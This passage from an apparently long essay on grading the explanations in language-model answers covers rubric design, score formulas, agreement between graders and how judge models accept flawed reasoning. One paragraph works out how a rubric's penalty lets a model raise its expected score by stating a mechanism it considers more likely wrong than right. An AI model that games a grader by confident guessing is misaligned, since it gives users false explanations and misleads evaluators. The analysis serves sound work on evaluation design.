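For one score, a language model divides the response into claims and draws an arrow between two claims wherever the response presents one as the cause or consequence of the other. It then judges whether the text clearly states each link in the arrow's direction. The score is the share of arrows that pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this measures whether the response expresses a coherent chain, not whether the chain is true. Answer D would probably get full marks because it plainly states that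 the acid dissolves the tablet faster and that too much of the drug reaches the blood as a result.

The other score comes from criteria written for the particular question, each marked from 1 to 10. One criterion for the pilots question concerns the effect on the war. A response gets 1 or 2 if it claims a sweeping change or no effect without giving reasons. To get 9 or 10, it has to work out the consequences for different theatres and periods, and weigh the extra pilots against limits such as training capacity and the supply of aircraft. A response could reach the top band whether it argues that the effect would be large or small.

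Wang and colleagues reproduce a response which argued that women pilots would have eased shortages without changing the outcome. The judge gave it 6 out of 10 on this criterion because its reasoning was plausible but too general. On another criterion it got 3, because it described the resistance to women pilots but didn't name any earlier change in American society that could have overcome it. Its average over five criteria was 5.

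A scale that starts at 1 also gives even the worst response a score above zero. When Wang and colleagues submitted responses that only reworded the question, they scored about 2% for their causal links but 10%, the lowest possible score, on the question-specific criteria.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has criteria for 850 questions in Chinese law. Its 39 legal experts spent an average of three hours on each question and produced about 12,500 rubric items. Most questions ask for a case analysis, and the rubric for these gives separate points for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. A reasoning step is typically worth 10 points and a fact 5. The judge awards the reasoning points whether or not the conclusion is right.

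For some questions, a response earns points for its steps only if they are in the right order. In a dispute about copyright in images that somebody made by prompting an AI system, a response must first establish that copyright law protects the images and then ask whether the defendants infringed the copyright, because without protection there is nothing to infringe. A response that reverses the steps gets no points for either. Order does not matter for other questions, such as whether a lawsuit meets the four conditions a court requires to accept it.

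An order rule makes sense when a later step depends on an earlier one, but it is harder to defend when the order is only a matter of presentation. Someone could explain the grapefruit interaction backwards, from muscle damage to the enzyme, and describe the same mechanism. Leading models scored about 6 to 8 points lower on reasoning in questions with a fixed order. Shi and colleagues conclude that ordered arguments are harder for models, but stricter marking could also lower the scores, and the comparison is between different sets of questions.

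Shi and colleagues also show how much a detailed rubric can change a mark. One answer concerned a couple who divorced, kept living together and then disagreed about lottery winnings. A judge model gave the answer 76.5 out of 80 points without the rubric and 49 with it. Under the rubric, the answer kept all 10 points for its conclusion but lost 15 for statutes, 10 for facts and 6 for analysis. The rubric exposed gaps behind a correct conclusion, but most of the lost points were for omissions rather than bad reasoning.

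### One item for each causal link

The second causal item in CausalGame requires a report to point out the misleading correlation and explain why it is not causal. A report that does only the first will probably get 2 of the 4 points, as will one that attempts both but does both vaguely, so the scores don't distinguish the two. If the judge could answer only yes or no, it would have to either pass or fail a report that did half of what the item requires. Splitting the item into two items worth 2 points each would avoid the problem.

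The same thing happens with a grapefruit item such as "Identifies the interaction and explains why it occurs". Splitting it gives "Advises the user to avoid grapefruit juice" and "Explains why the juice is a problem". Answer A, which only gives the advice, now clearly meets the first and fails the second. Answer B could still get the second past a lenient grader. To prevent this, the author of the rubric has to write out the explanation that the grader should look for, with one item for each causal link:

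1. States that grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut.
2. States that this enzyme normally breaks down the drug, so that blocking it lets more of the drug into the blood.
3. States that the higher level of the drug makes muscle damage likelier.

Shi and colleagues require every rubric item to contain a single scoring point, have only one possible reading and not overlap with other items. The second item above can count as a single point even though it mentions both what the enzyme does and what happens when the juice blocks it, because it rewards the link between the two. If "More of the drug reaches the blood" were a separate item, it would reward any answer that stated this effect, including answer D, which attributes it to the acid.

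The wording of an item also determines how much detail an answer must give. If the first item required the name CYP3A4, answer C would fail it, even though "an enzyme in your gut" is enough detail for a patient.

Splitting can also change the weights by accident. If every item is worth 2 points, a chain of three links is worth 6 points, and the same chain divided into six links is worth 12. Unless the author fixes the total for the explanation first, the conclusion will make up a smaller share of the score just because the mechanism is described in more detail. Whether finer items also make grading more reliable needs to be tested.

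### Adding up the points

HealthBench, the test built on health conversations, has a simple formula for turning such items into a score:

score = points earned, including negative points ÷ positive points available

The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a public library of evaluations, includes a scoring example based on a conversation with a woman who has diabetes and is afraid of needles. Her doctor wants her to start insulin. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It deducts 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an explanation that is too complicated. A response that meets all four positive criteria and has neither fault scores 22 out of 22, or 100%.

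If the same response had also invented a clinical fact, it would have scored (22 − 8)/22, or 64%. A response that only referred her to her doctor and invented a fact would score (4 − 8)/22, or −18%. The denominator contains only positive points, so a perfect response always scores 100%, however many penalties the rubric lists. A single response can score below zero, but the program limits the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

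Applying this formula to the five answers requires a rubric for the grapefruit question. In this example, the correct advice is worth 4 points and each of the three links is worth 2, for a total of 10 positive points. A response loses 3 points for a false mechanism, which means attributing the interaction to something other than the blocked enzyme.

| Answer | Advice (4) | Links (3 × 2) | False mechanism (−3) | Points | Score |
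|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: avoid the juice | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| B: avoid it, because the two interact | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| C: avoid it, with the enzyme explained | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| D: avoid it, because of the acid | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 10% |
| E: the enzyme is blocked, so the drug is weaker | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20% |

The mechanism items make C stand out from the other answers with sound advice, and B gains nothing from its empty "because".

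D scores lower than A, which gives no reason. Without the penalty, D would tie with A and B. An evaluator who sets a penalty like this has decided that a false explanation is worse than none. That is defensible here, because the acid story could mislead someone about when the juice is safe to drink.

The size of the penalty also determines when guessing raises a model's expected score. Suppose a model has a mechanism in mind that is right with probability *p*, and, for simplicity, that a right mechanism earns all 6 points and a wrong one loses 3. The expected gain from stating it is 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 3 points, which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. Under this rubric, a model can therefore raise its expected score by stating a mechanism even if it is more likely wrong than right. The evaluator would have to raise the penalty to 6 points for guessing to help only when the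 mechanism is probably right.

The most troubling result in the table is that E scores higher than D. D's explanation is false, but its advice is safe. E earns 2 points for saying that the juice blocks an enzyme, but it gets the effect backwards, and a user who believed it might ask for a higher dose.

This ranking depends on how the author words the penalty. If the item read "States any false causal link", E would also lose 3 points, score −1 and rank below D. But E's error about what the enzyme does has already lost it the credit for the second link and the 4 points for the advice, so the penalty would punish the same mistake again.

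### When the conclusion is wrong

If points are simply added, credit for an explanation can make up for a wrong conclusion. For example, another answer, F, describes all three links correctly but ends with the advice that a daily glass is fine because muscle damage is rare. F gets 6 points, two more than A, although A's advice is sound and F's contradicts the drug's label.

An evaluator can prevent this with a *gate*, a rule that gives no credit for the explanation if the conclusion is wrong. A milder alternative is a *cap*, which limits the total credit for a response with a wrong conclusion. The table shows the points under each rule, with the cap set at 3.

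| Answer | Addition | Gate | Cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The gate puts D ahead of E. The cap of 3 leaves E ahead, because E's 2 points are under the limit, but it moves F from above A to below A. The evaluator would have to set the cap below 1 to put D ahead of E. For answers like E and F, which have a wrong conclusion and no penalties, the gate is the same as a cap of zero, and addition is the same as a cap of 6 or more. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much a good explanation can be worth to someone who receives the wrong advice.

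Addition suits an evaluator who wants to measure a model's knowledge. E shows some knowledge of the interaction, and F shows nearly complete knowledge of it. Shi and colleagues take this approach in their case-analysis questions, where a wrong conclusion does not affect the points for reasoning. This makes good sense in law, because two competent lawyers may analyse a case in much the same way and disagree about the result.

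A gate fits the definition of a mechanism, because nothing makes a false conclusion true, so on this view a response with a false conclusion has no mechanism to credit. A gate also makes sense when users will act on the conclusion and ignore the rest. But it gives both E and F zero, although E misunderstood the enzyme and F went wrong only at the last step. It also increases the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a response with the right conclusion and a perfect explanation loses 4 of its 10 points under addition and all 10 under a gate.

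PLawBench does use a strict gate in another part of the test, where the model has to question a client who has left out important facts. A response earns up to 3 points for each useful question, depending on how much the missing fact matters, but loses all its points if it encourages the client to falsify evidence or evade the law. This gate penalises harm rather than a wrong conclusion, on the judgement that useful questions cannot make up for that harm.

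A cap preserves the difference between E and F while keeping both below an answer with sound advice and no explanation. But somebody has to choose the number, and the facts about grapefruit juice give no reason to prefer 3 to 2. With a cap of 3, a response with two correct links gets the same total as a response with three.

Caps can also prevent fluent writing or a long list of consequences from making up for a missing explanation. WhatIfBench has no correct conclusions to check, so Wang and colleagues cap the average mark of responses with other faults. A response that gives conclusions without explaining the mechanisms can average at most 6 out of 10, and one that does not address the question's premise can average at most 4.

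But Wang and colleagues have the judge model apply these limits while it is marking. They instruct it to score every criterion independently and also to keep the average below the cap. When the average of the independent marks is too high, the judge can follow both instructions only by lowering marks that the response deserved, which makes the marks for individual criteria harder to interpret.

It is cleaner to have the judge mark each item and a program combine the marks into a score. In the Inspect Evals version of HealthBench, the judge model already considers each criterion in a separate request. An evaluator who keeps those marks can compute totals under different rules (addition, a gate and several caps) without grading anything again, and can see whether the choice of rule changes the ranking of the models.

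## Do graders agree about explanations as well as they agree about answers?

Calculating totals under different rules is useful only if the underlying marks are reliable. An evaluator can check this by having a second grader mark the same responses independently. If the two often disagree about an item, the marks for that item mean little because they depend on who did the grading. Agreement does not prove that the marks are right, since two graders can make the same mistake.

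Two graders will hardly ever disagree about whether a response advises against grapefruit juice. They may well disagree about whether it explains why.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders check 200 responses against the criterion that a response explains why the juice is a problem. Each grader passes 160 responses (80%), and they give the same verdict on 170 (85%). The 85% figure overstates how well they agree, because if each had passed 80% of the responses at random, they would both have passed 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both failed 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68%.

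*Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two graders, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less. Here, 0.53 is a fairer summary than 85% because each grader failed 40 responses, but they agreed on only 25 of them.

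Kappa also depends on what share of responses the graders pass. If each grader had passed half and they had still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70. So kappas from different sets of responses are only roughly comparable.

Researchers often measure agreement on scaled marks with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the responses and not from the graders.

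### Same solutions, different verdicts on the reasoning

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared graders' verdicts on answers and on reasoning. Twelve language models attempted school-level word problems in eleven languages. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, received each problem with the correct answer and the model's solution. It checked whether the final answer was right and whether the solution showed what Beesetty calls compositional collapse, which means mentioning a necessary part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later dropping or misusing it. One native speaker of each language then graded a sample of 179 solutions, marking whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the solution had mentioned a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

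The judge and the native speakers agreed on 97.8% of the answers (kappa 0.932). For the 142 solutions that the native speakers considered wrong, the judge and the speakers agreed about the reasoning failure only 50.7% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 45.7% agreement, so kappa was 0.093. The judge found the failure in 94 of these solutions, and the native speakers found it in 52.

To test whether the category was too vague to apply consistently, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language grade the 142 solutions without seeing the earlier labels. The second speakers answered "unclear" for 21. On the other 121, they agreed with the first speakers' labels 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.659. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem lay with the judge or its instructions.

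The judge's instructions differed from the people's in four ways:

- The judge's definition covered details that a solution noticed or invented, while the people's covered only details that it noticed.
- The judge had to search every solution for several kinds of failure, while the people answered a single yes-or-no question about solutions they considered wrong.
- The people saw an example of the failure, and the judge did not.
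- The judge's instructions told it to grade against the reference answer.

Beesetty then gave the same model the exact instructions the human graders had received. On the 106 solutions to which everyone gave a definite label, the model's kappa with the second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost as high as the kappa between the two human groups.

| Graders compared | Solutions | Kappa on the reasoning failure |
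|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First native speakers and judge with its original instructions | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second native speakers and judge with its original instructions | 121 | 0.094 |
| First native speakers and judge with the people's instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second native speakers and judge with the people's instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with its original instructions and judge with the people's instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

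The last row shows that new instructions changed the model's labels so much that it barely agreed with its own earlier grading. Because Beesetty changed all four features of the instructions at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The human figure may also be slightly too high. Both groups saw the same example, so they may have agreed partly because it led them to the same narrow reading of the definition. The figure also leaves out the unclear cases. When Beesetty counted them all as yes, the kappa between the two groups fell to 0.467, though counting them all as no left it at 0.650.

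Some of the original disagreement came from faulty problems. In two of them, a man called Ibrahim has dogs whose puppies have spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key still gave 89%, while the translated text supported 11%, so models that answered 11% were marked wrong. In the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions to these problems, the judge found the reasoning failure 27 times, while the two groups of native speakers found it 4 and 8 times. One reviewer noted that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the text never mentioned spots. But even without the whole round of problems that contained this fault, the kappa between the judge and the first group of native speakers was only 0.180.

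The labels also overlapped. In half of the failed solutions, the judge found evidence of more than one kind of failure. A program then gave each solution the first label that applied, so compositional collapse accounted for anywhere from 26% to 76% of failures, depending on the order of the program's checks.

Beesetty's study labels failures in reasoning and does not score explanations for credit. To apply its category, a grader must follow a detail through a whole solution and decide what happened to it. A mechanism criterion such as "States that grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut" takes much less work to grade, because a grader can often check it by finding one sentence. Agreement on such a criterion could well be higher.

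### How well people agree with each other

Medical educators have graded written reasoning for longer than evaluators of language models have. The IDEA instrument scores the notes trainees write when admitting a patient to hospital. Its name stands for an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives. According to Jiang and colleagues, studies of IDEA found intraclass correlations of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. Graders therefore agreed about the reasoning at least as well as they did about the reporting. This moderate agreement is good enough for giving trainees feedback but not for making career decisions about them.

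In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues suspected that the original instrument was unreliable because it did not describe what each score meant. They kept its four parts and defined every score. An explanation of the leading diagnosis now earns one point if it cites one objective finding, such as a test result, and two points if it cites two or more. When three physicians graded the same 50 notes with the revised version, their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.84. It had been 0.55 with the original version, but that figure comes from only 15 notes and has a confidence interval of −0.08 to 0.84.

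The new definitions probably explain only part of the improvement in agreement. The graders belonged to the panel that wrote them, which had already discussed its disagreements over 90 other notes. The revised marks also require less judgement. The physicians did not have the patients' full records, so they graded whether a note displayed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. Graders can count findings consistently without deciding whether those findings support the diagnosis.

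In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025), clinicians gave each note one score for listing and ranking specific diagnoses and another for explaining them. Neither score measures whether the diagnosis was correct. At New York University, two graders scored 76 notes, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 for the diagnoses and 0.77 for the explanations. At the University of Cincinnati, three graders scored 20 notes, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.84. Using clearly defined marks, the graders agreed about explanations roughly as well as they agreed about lists of diagnoses.

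The language models in the same study were worse at scoring explanations. Schaye and colleagues trained two small models on the clinicians' scores to predict all three levels of the explanation score. The models performed too poorly on the lower two levels, so the researchers used them only to separate the best explanations from the rest.

*Rubrik's Cube*, the general-purpose rubric from Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, tries to make grading consistent by breaking it into yes-or-no steps. It sorts explanations into three types, each of which contains everything in the type before it:

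- A commentary states a choice and gives a reason for it.
- A justification also gives evidence.
- An argument also uses emotional appeals and qualifying words to persuade the reader.

The grader first looks for a choice and a reason, and stops if either is missing. The grader then answers six yes-or-no questions about the explanation's grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. If the explanation passes all six, the grader looks for evidence and asks whether it is plausible. If it is, the grader finally looks for persuasive language and asks whether the writer's position is clear. The result is a type and a verdict of good or bad, such as "good commentary" or "bad justification".

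Two experts applied the rubric to explanations that people and language models had written for 80 questions. The questions tested common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay marking. The experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual steps.

These figures come from a measure that Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed, and are not kappas. The measure penalises a disagreement according to how far apart the two labels are in the hierarchy. The experts and the model that served as the third grader also classified most of the explanations as justifications and few as bad, and graders who nearly always choose the same label will often agree whatever they read. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues noticed a similar problem with judge models, which favoured the justification label so much that it could inflate their agreement. GPT-4o, the model closest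 to the experts, scored 0.476 on a second measure designed to correct for this.

The rubric also does not assess the quality of the reasoning, as Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge. Two graders could therefore agree that answer D is a good commentary even though the mechanism it gives is false.

### Judge models against experts

When a judge model disagrees with an expert, an evaluator needs to know how often a second expert would have disagreed too. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, asked this about German law exams, where students must work through a case in writing and reach the conclusion only at the end. Their mark scheme has ten parts:

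| Part of the solution | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 |
| Knowledge of legal doctrine | 15 |
| Application of the rules to the facts | 15 |
| Identification of the issues | 10 |
| Use of the right legal provisions | 10 |
| Depth on the main problems | 10 |
| Method | 10 |
| Organisation | 5 |
| Terminology | 3 |
| Formal correctness | 2 |

The result is worth 20 points, the reasoning 70 and the presentation 10. Under its instructions, the judge also can't give points for legal buzzwords that the solution neither defines nor applies to the facts, which would rule out the legal equivalent of answer B.

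Nagl and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini as a judge on 45 solutions to 15 cases. People had written a third of the solutions alone and a third with AI help, and language models had written the rest. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The judge's marks correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.60 on whether a solution reached the pass mark of 50 points. The judge was neither stricter nor more lenient overall, but its mark typically differed from the reviewers' average by about 11 points.

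The reviewers were hardly closer to one another. On average, the highest and lowest of the three marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart, which can be the difference between a fail and a comfortable pass. The intraclass correlation for the average of three reviewers was 0.84, which implies about 0.64 for a single reviewer. Such variation is normal in grading German law exams. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Clemens Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for each exam were 6.5 points apart on average.

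Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each reviewer, the test compares how closely that person and the judge match the other reviewers, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge did well enough to replace three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but none of them on solutions written by language models. These results are only a rough indication because there were so few reviewers and solutions.

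The judge and the reviewers agreed most about the result and the identification of issues, and least about terminology and formal correctness. This suggests that explanations aren't simply harder to grade than answers, because agreement was lowest on presentation rather than reasoning. However, a part worth only two or three points also leaves little room for marks to vary together, which may partly explain the low agreement.

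People agree much more closely in mathematics, and judge models fall well short of them. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts marked the solutions step by step, and a second person marked 50 of them using the same mark scheme. Four judge models marked all 224, with the reference solution and mark scheme in their prompts. The judges also marked 224 solutions to the same problems that language models had written while posing as students.

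| Grader | Same mark as the expert, students' solutions | Two or more points off, students' solutions | Same mark as the expert, models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person (50 solutions) | 82.0% | 0% | not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

None of the four model judges gave the expert's exact mark more than 38% of the time. The second human grader did so for 82% of the solutions and was never off by two points or more. Newer models have since replaced all four judges.

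Of Gemini's 64 worst disagreements with the experts, 26 were about how severely to penalize a mistake. Gemini often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error, while the experts applied the mark scheme strictly. These disagreements are partly about marking conventions, so better instructions might help.

In three other prompts, Mao and colleagues asked the judge to follow the student's line of thought, add a separate checking step, or combine several votes. Gemini matched the expert's mark between 35% and 39% of the time with these prompts, about the same as before. Qwen and Gemini also both stayed below 40% when shown two marked solutions to the same problem. Mao and colleagues then rewrote 72 badly marked solutions in a tidy standard format, and Gemini was still at least two points off on 64 of them.

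All four judges did better at grading solutions by language models than solutions by students. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because students' mistakes are more varied and less predictable. The students' solutions were also handwritten, and software converted them to text. Mao and colleagues corrected the text and removed samples where conversion errors seemed likely to affect the marks, but any remaining errors would have made only the students' solutions harder to grade. In the German law test, by contrast, the judge's marks correlated more strongly with the reviewers' on solutions written by people (0.76) than on solutions by language models (0.64).

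In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), two experts in science education reviewed the scores that three language models had given to teaching materials, along with the models' written reasons. The experts accepted 86.1% of the reasons but only 69.6% of the scores. The gap was widest for Claude, with 82% of its reasons accepted and 37% of its scores. This does not necessarily mean that explanations are easier to agree on than scores, because the experts were approving or rejecting text they had already read, which is easier than grading independently and arriving at the same view. A reviewer can also find the reasons unobjectionable and still think they support a different score.

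### The task, the instructions and the grader

Agreement between graders seems to depend more on how much a criterion leaves to their judgement than on whether it concerns an answer or an explanation. Lawyers who use the same detailed mark scheme can still differ by 24 points, so no judge model can agree closely with all of them. Beesetty's judge and native speakers nearly always agreed about answers because checking a number against an answer key leaves much less to interpret. But explanations are not always so open to interpretation. With a step-by-step mark scheme, Mao and colleagues' second marker usually gave exactly the same mark as the first, and the clinicians who used defined marks agreed about explanations almost as well as about diagnoses.

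Beesetty's experiment is the best evidence for the effect of instructions, because only the instructions changed while the model and the solutions stayed the same. The improvement from IDEA to its revision also suggests an effect, but it is weaker evidence because the notes were different and the graders had had more practice.

Agreement also depends on the grader. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* had the mark scheme that let two people agree closely, but they still could not match that level of agreement. Judge models also differ from one another: given Beesetty's original instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 found the reasoning failure in about two thirds of the solutions, while Qwen2.5-32b found it in about 13%. Still, Mao and colleagues' alternative prompts mostly changed the judge's procedure and not the definition of what earns a mark, which is one of the things Beesetty changed. A fuller statement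 of the experts' marking conventions might have narrowed the gap between the judges and the experts.

How closely graders need to agree depends on how their marks will be used. Nagl and colleagues had five other judge models mark the same legal solutions and ranked 12 AI systems by each judge's marks. These rankings correlated with the original judge's at 0.92 to 0.97, because many disagreements about single solutions cancel out in an average. Averaging doesn't help a student who receives one mark or a developer who wants to know whether a particular explanation is sound.

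## Which bad explanations do graders accept, and which good ones do they reject?

Graders can agree about an explanation and still be wrong. To measure their accuracy, researchers need explanations whose quality they already know. They usually take a sound explanation and deliberately add a mistake, called a *planted error*. A grader who gives the altered version full marks has missed the error.

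### Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, planted errors in solutions to mathematics problems but kept the final answers correct. They did this in four ways:

- They removed an essential step.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information the question no longer gave.
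- They had a language model replace the working with circular text, which asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions. Nine models graded them from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Sun and colleagues counted any grade below 3 as a success, so a model did not have to identify the flaw. They also had 195 American adults grade a sample of the easier solutions on the same scale.

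| Grader | Flawed solutions given full marks |
|---|---|
| o1 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% |
| People (easier problems only) | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |

The nine models missed flaws mainly when the answer was right. None gave full marks to more than 2.6% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. The models had little trouble with the mathematics itself, and each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems.

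To find out why, Sun and colleagues had another language model classify what the judges wrote while grading. Judges often solved the problem themselves, found that their answer matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without mentioning the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but concluded that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

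These classifications are rough, since they matched human labels only about three quarters of the time. A second experiment gives firmer evidence. For each of four open models, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the model had passed and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then reversed their verdicts in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model. These reversals show that the original verdicts depended on the correct final answer. They don't show that the models had detected the planted errors, since a careful judge would also fail a solution with a wrong answer.

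A judge that works this way costs more than final-answer grading and gives the evaluator little extra information. If it has learned that people on simvastatin should avoid grapefruit juice, it may pass answers B and D simply because both give that advice.

Some of the failures may reflect a disagreement about standards. The judges usually caught circular reasoning and did worst on missing steps, where people also performed close to chance. One of the six worked examples in the grading instructions was a shuffled solution that earned 1 out of 3, so a judge that gave full marks to shuffled steps did not follow its instructions. But none of the examples had a missing step, and the scale mentioned only "logical leaps". Many teachers would fill in a missing step like Henry's subtraction for themselves and move on.

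Answer B has the same kind of gap. A pharmacologist who reads "because the two interact" already knows what the interaction is, and may credit the response with an explanation it never gave.

Graders sometimes accepted even circular explanations. In one problem, Jeff owns 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The planted solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and stated that the number of trucks had to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. The solution did mention that 20 and its double add up to 60, which confirms the answer but does not show how to find it.

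In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had each of ten models write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation. In a separate request, they then asked the same model whether the response combined a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

| Model | Own wrong explanations recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% |
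| GPT-5.2 | 83% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% |
| Mistral Large | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 47% |
| All | 79% |

GPT-5 recognised about half of the bad explanations here, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. But the ranking doesn't reliably show which model would make the best judge. Nobody independently checked that the explanations were wrong, so a model could score badly because it had failed to plant an error, or well because its errors were crude. The correct response was also always "yes", so a model that answered yes every time would have scored 100%. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this habit from real recognition.

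When models were asked to write an explanation that was incomplete rather than wrong, they recognised only 46% of their own attempts as incomplete. This is doubtful as further evidence that judges would be too generous to answer B, because the instructions gave an example of an incomplete reason that was nearly complete. In the example, 11 is the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Any number between 1 and 25 that is not divisible by 2 or 3 is prime, so a judge could reasonably accept that reason.

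### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

A persuasive explanation can also keep graders from rejecting a wrong conclusion. In *CLEXEVAL*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) had two small models diagnose 40 rare medical cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the responses on seven qualities, each from 0 to 1. In the version with the fewest clues, the average score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.453, while GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication.

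Ajmal and colleagues then collected 142 outputs that the human panel had scored at 0.25 or less. Four judge models scored these outputs with access to the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. The researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as a pass.

| Judge | Failed outputs that the judge passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% |
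| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 100% (of 138 with a valid score) |

In one case, the reasoning mentioned signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of a newborn's stomach, but the final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. The experts gave the diagnosis 0, but the automated judges gave it full credit.

Ajmal and colleagues attribute such passes to fluent, medical-sounding prose. A judge that only looked for the right words might also pass these outputs, because the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the reasoning in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. It also included no good outputs, so HuatuoGPT-o1 may pass everything.

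All four judges were small or old models. Stronger judges do much better when they can work out the answer themselves, as the 2.6% figure for wrong mathematical answers shows, but style may affect them too. Sun and colleagues made 240 more wrong solutions that imitated the tone and layout of the official ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks to only one of these, GPT-5.4 to 6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 to 11%, up from 2.6% of the original wrong solutions for Opus. The problems in the two sets were not identical, so the imitation may not account for the whole increase.

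Strong judges are much easier to mislead about facts they can't derive. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges about answers to general-knowledge questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States. The judges had no reference answer and had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. They saw either the answer alone or the answer with the long chain of reasoning that the answering model had written first.

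When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the questions, it got 46.4% right. The table shows how often three judges accepted its wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted without the reasoning | Wrong answers accepted with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% |

These judges were roughly as accurate as one could hope when they saw only the answer, and far less accurate when they also saw the reasoning. But when a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, seeing the reasoning lowered the share of wrong answers that Claude accepted from 29% to 8%, apparently because Claude could see the mistakes. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, the reasoning raised that share from 50% to 86%.

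Tu and colleagues asked judges to grade the answer, not the explanation, and did not let them reason before replying. A judge that can reason first or look things up might be harder to mislead. Still, the results show the risk of asking a judge about answer D when it has neither pharmacological knowledge nor a reference explanation.

### True statements that explain nothing

Suppose answer D said only, "Avoid grapefruit juice, because it is acidic." The advice is sound and the juice is acidic, so a grader who checked each statement separately would find nothing false, even though the acidity does not explain the advice.

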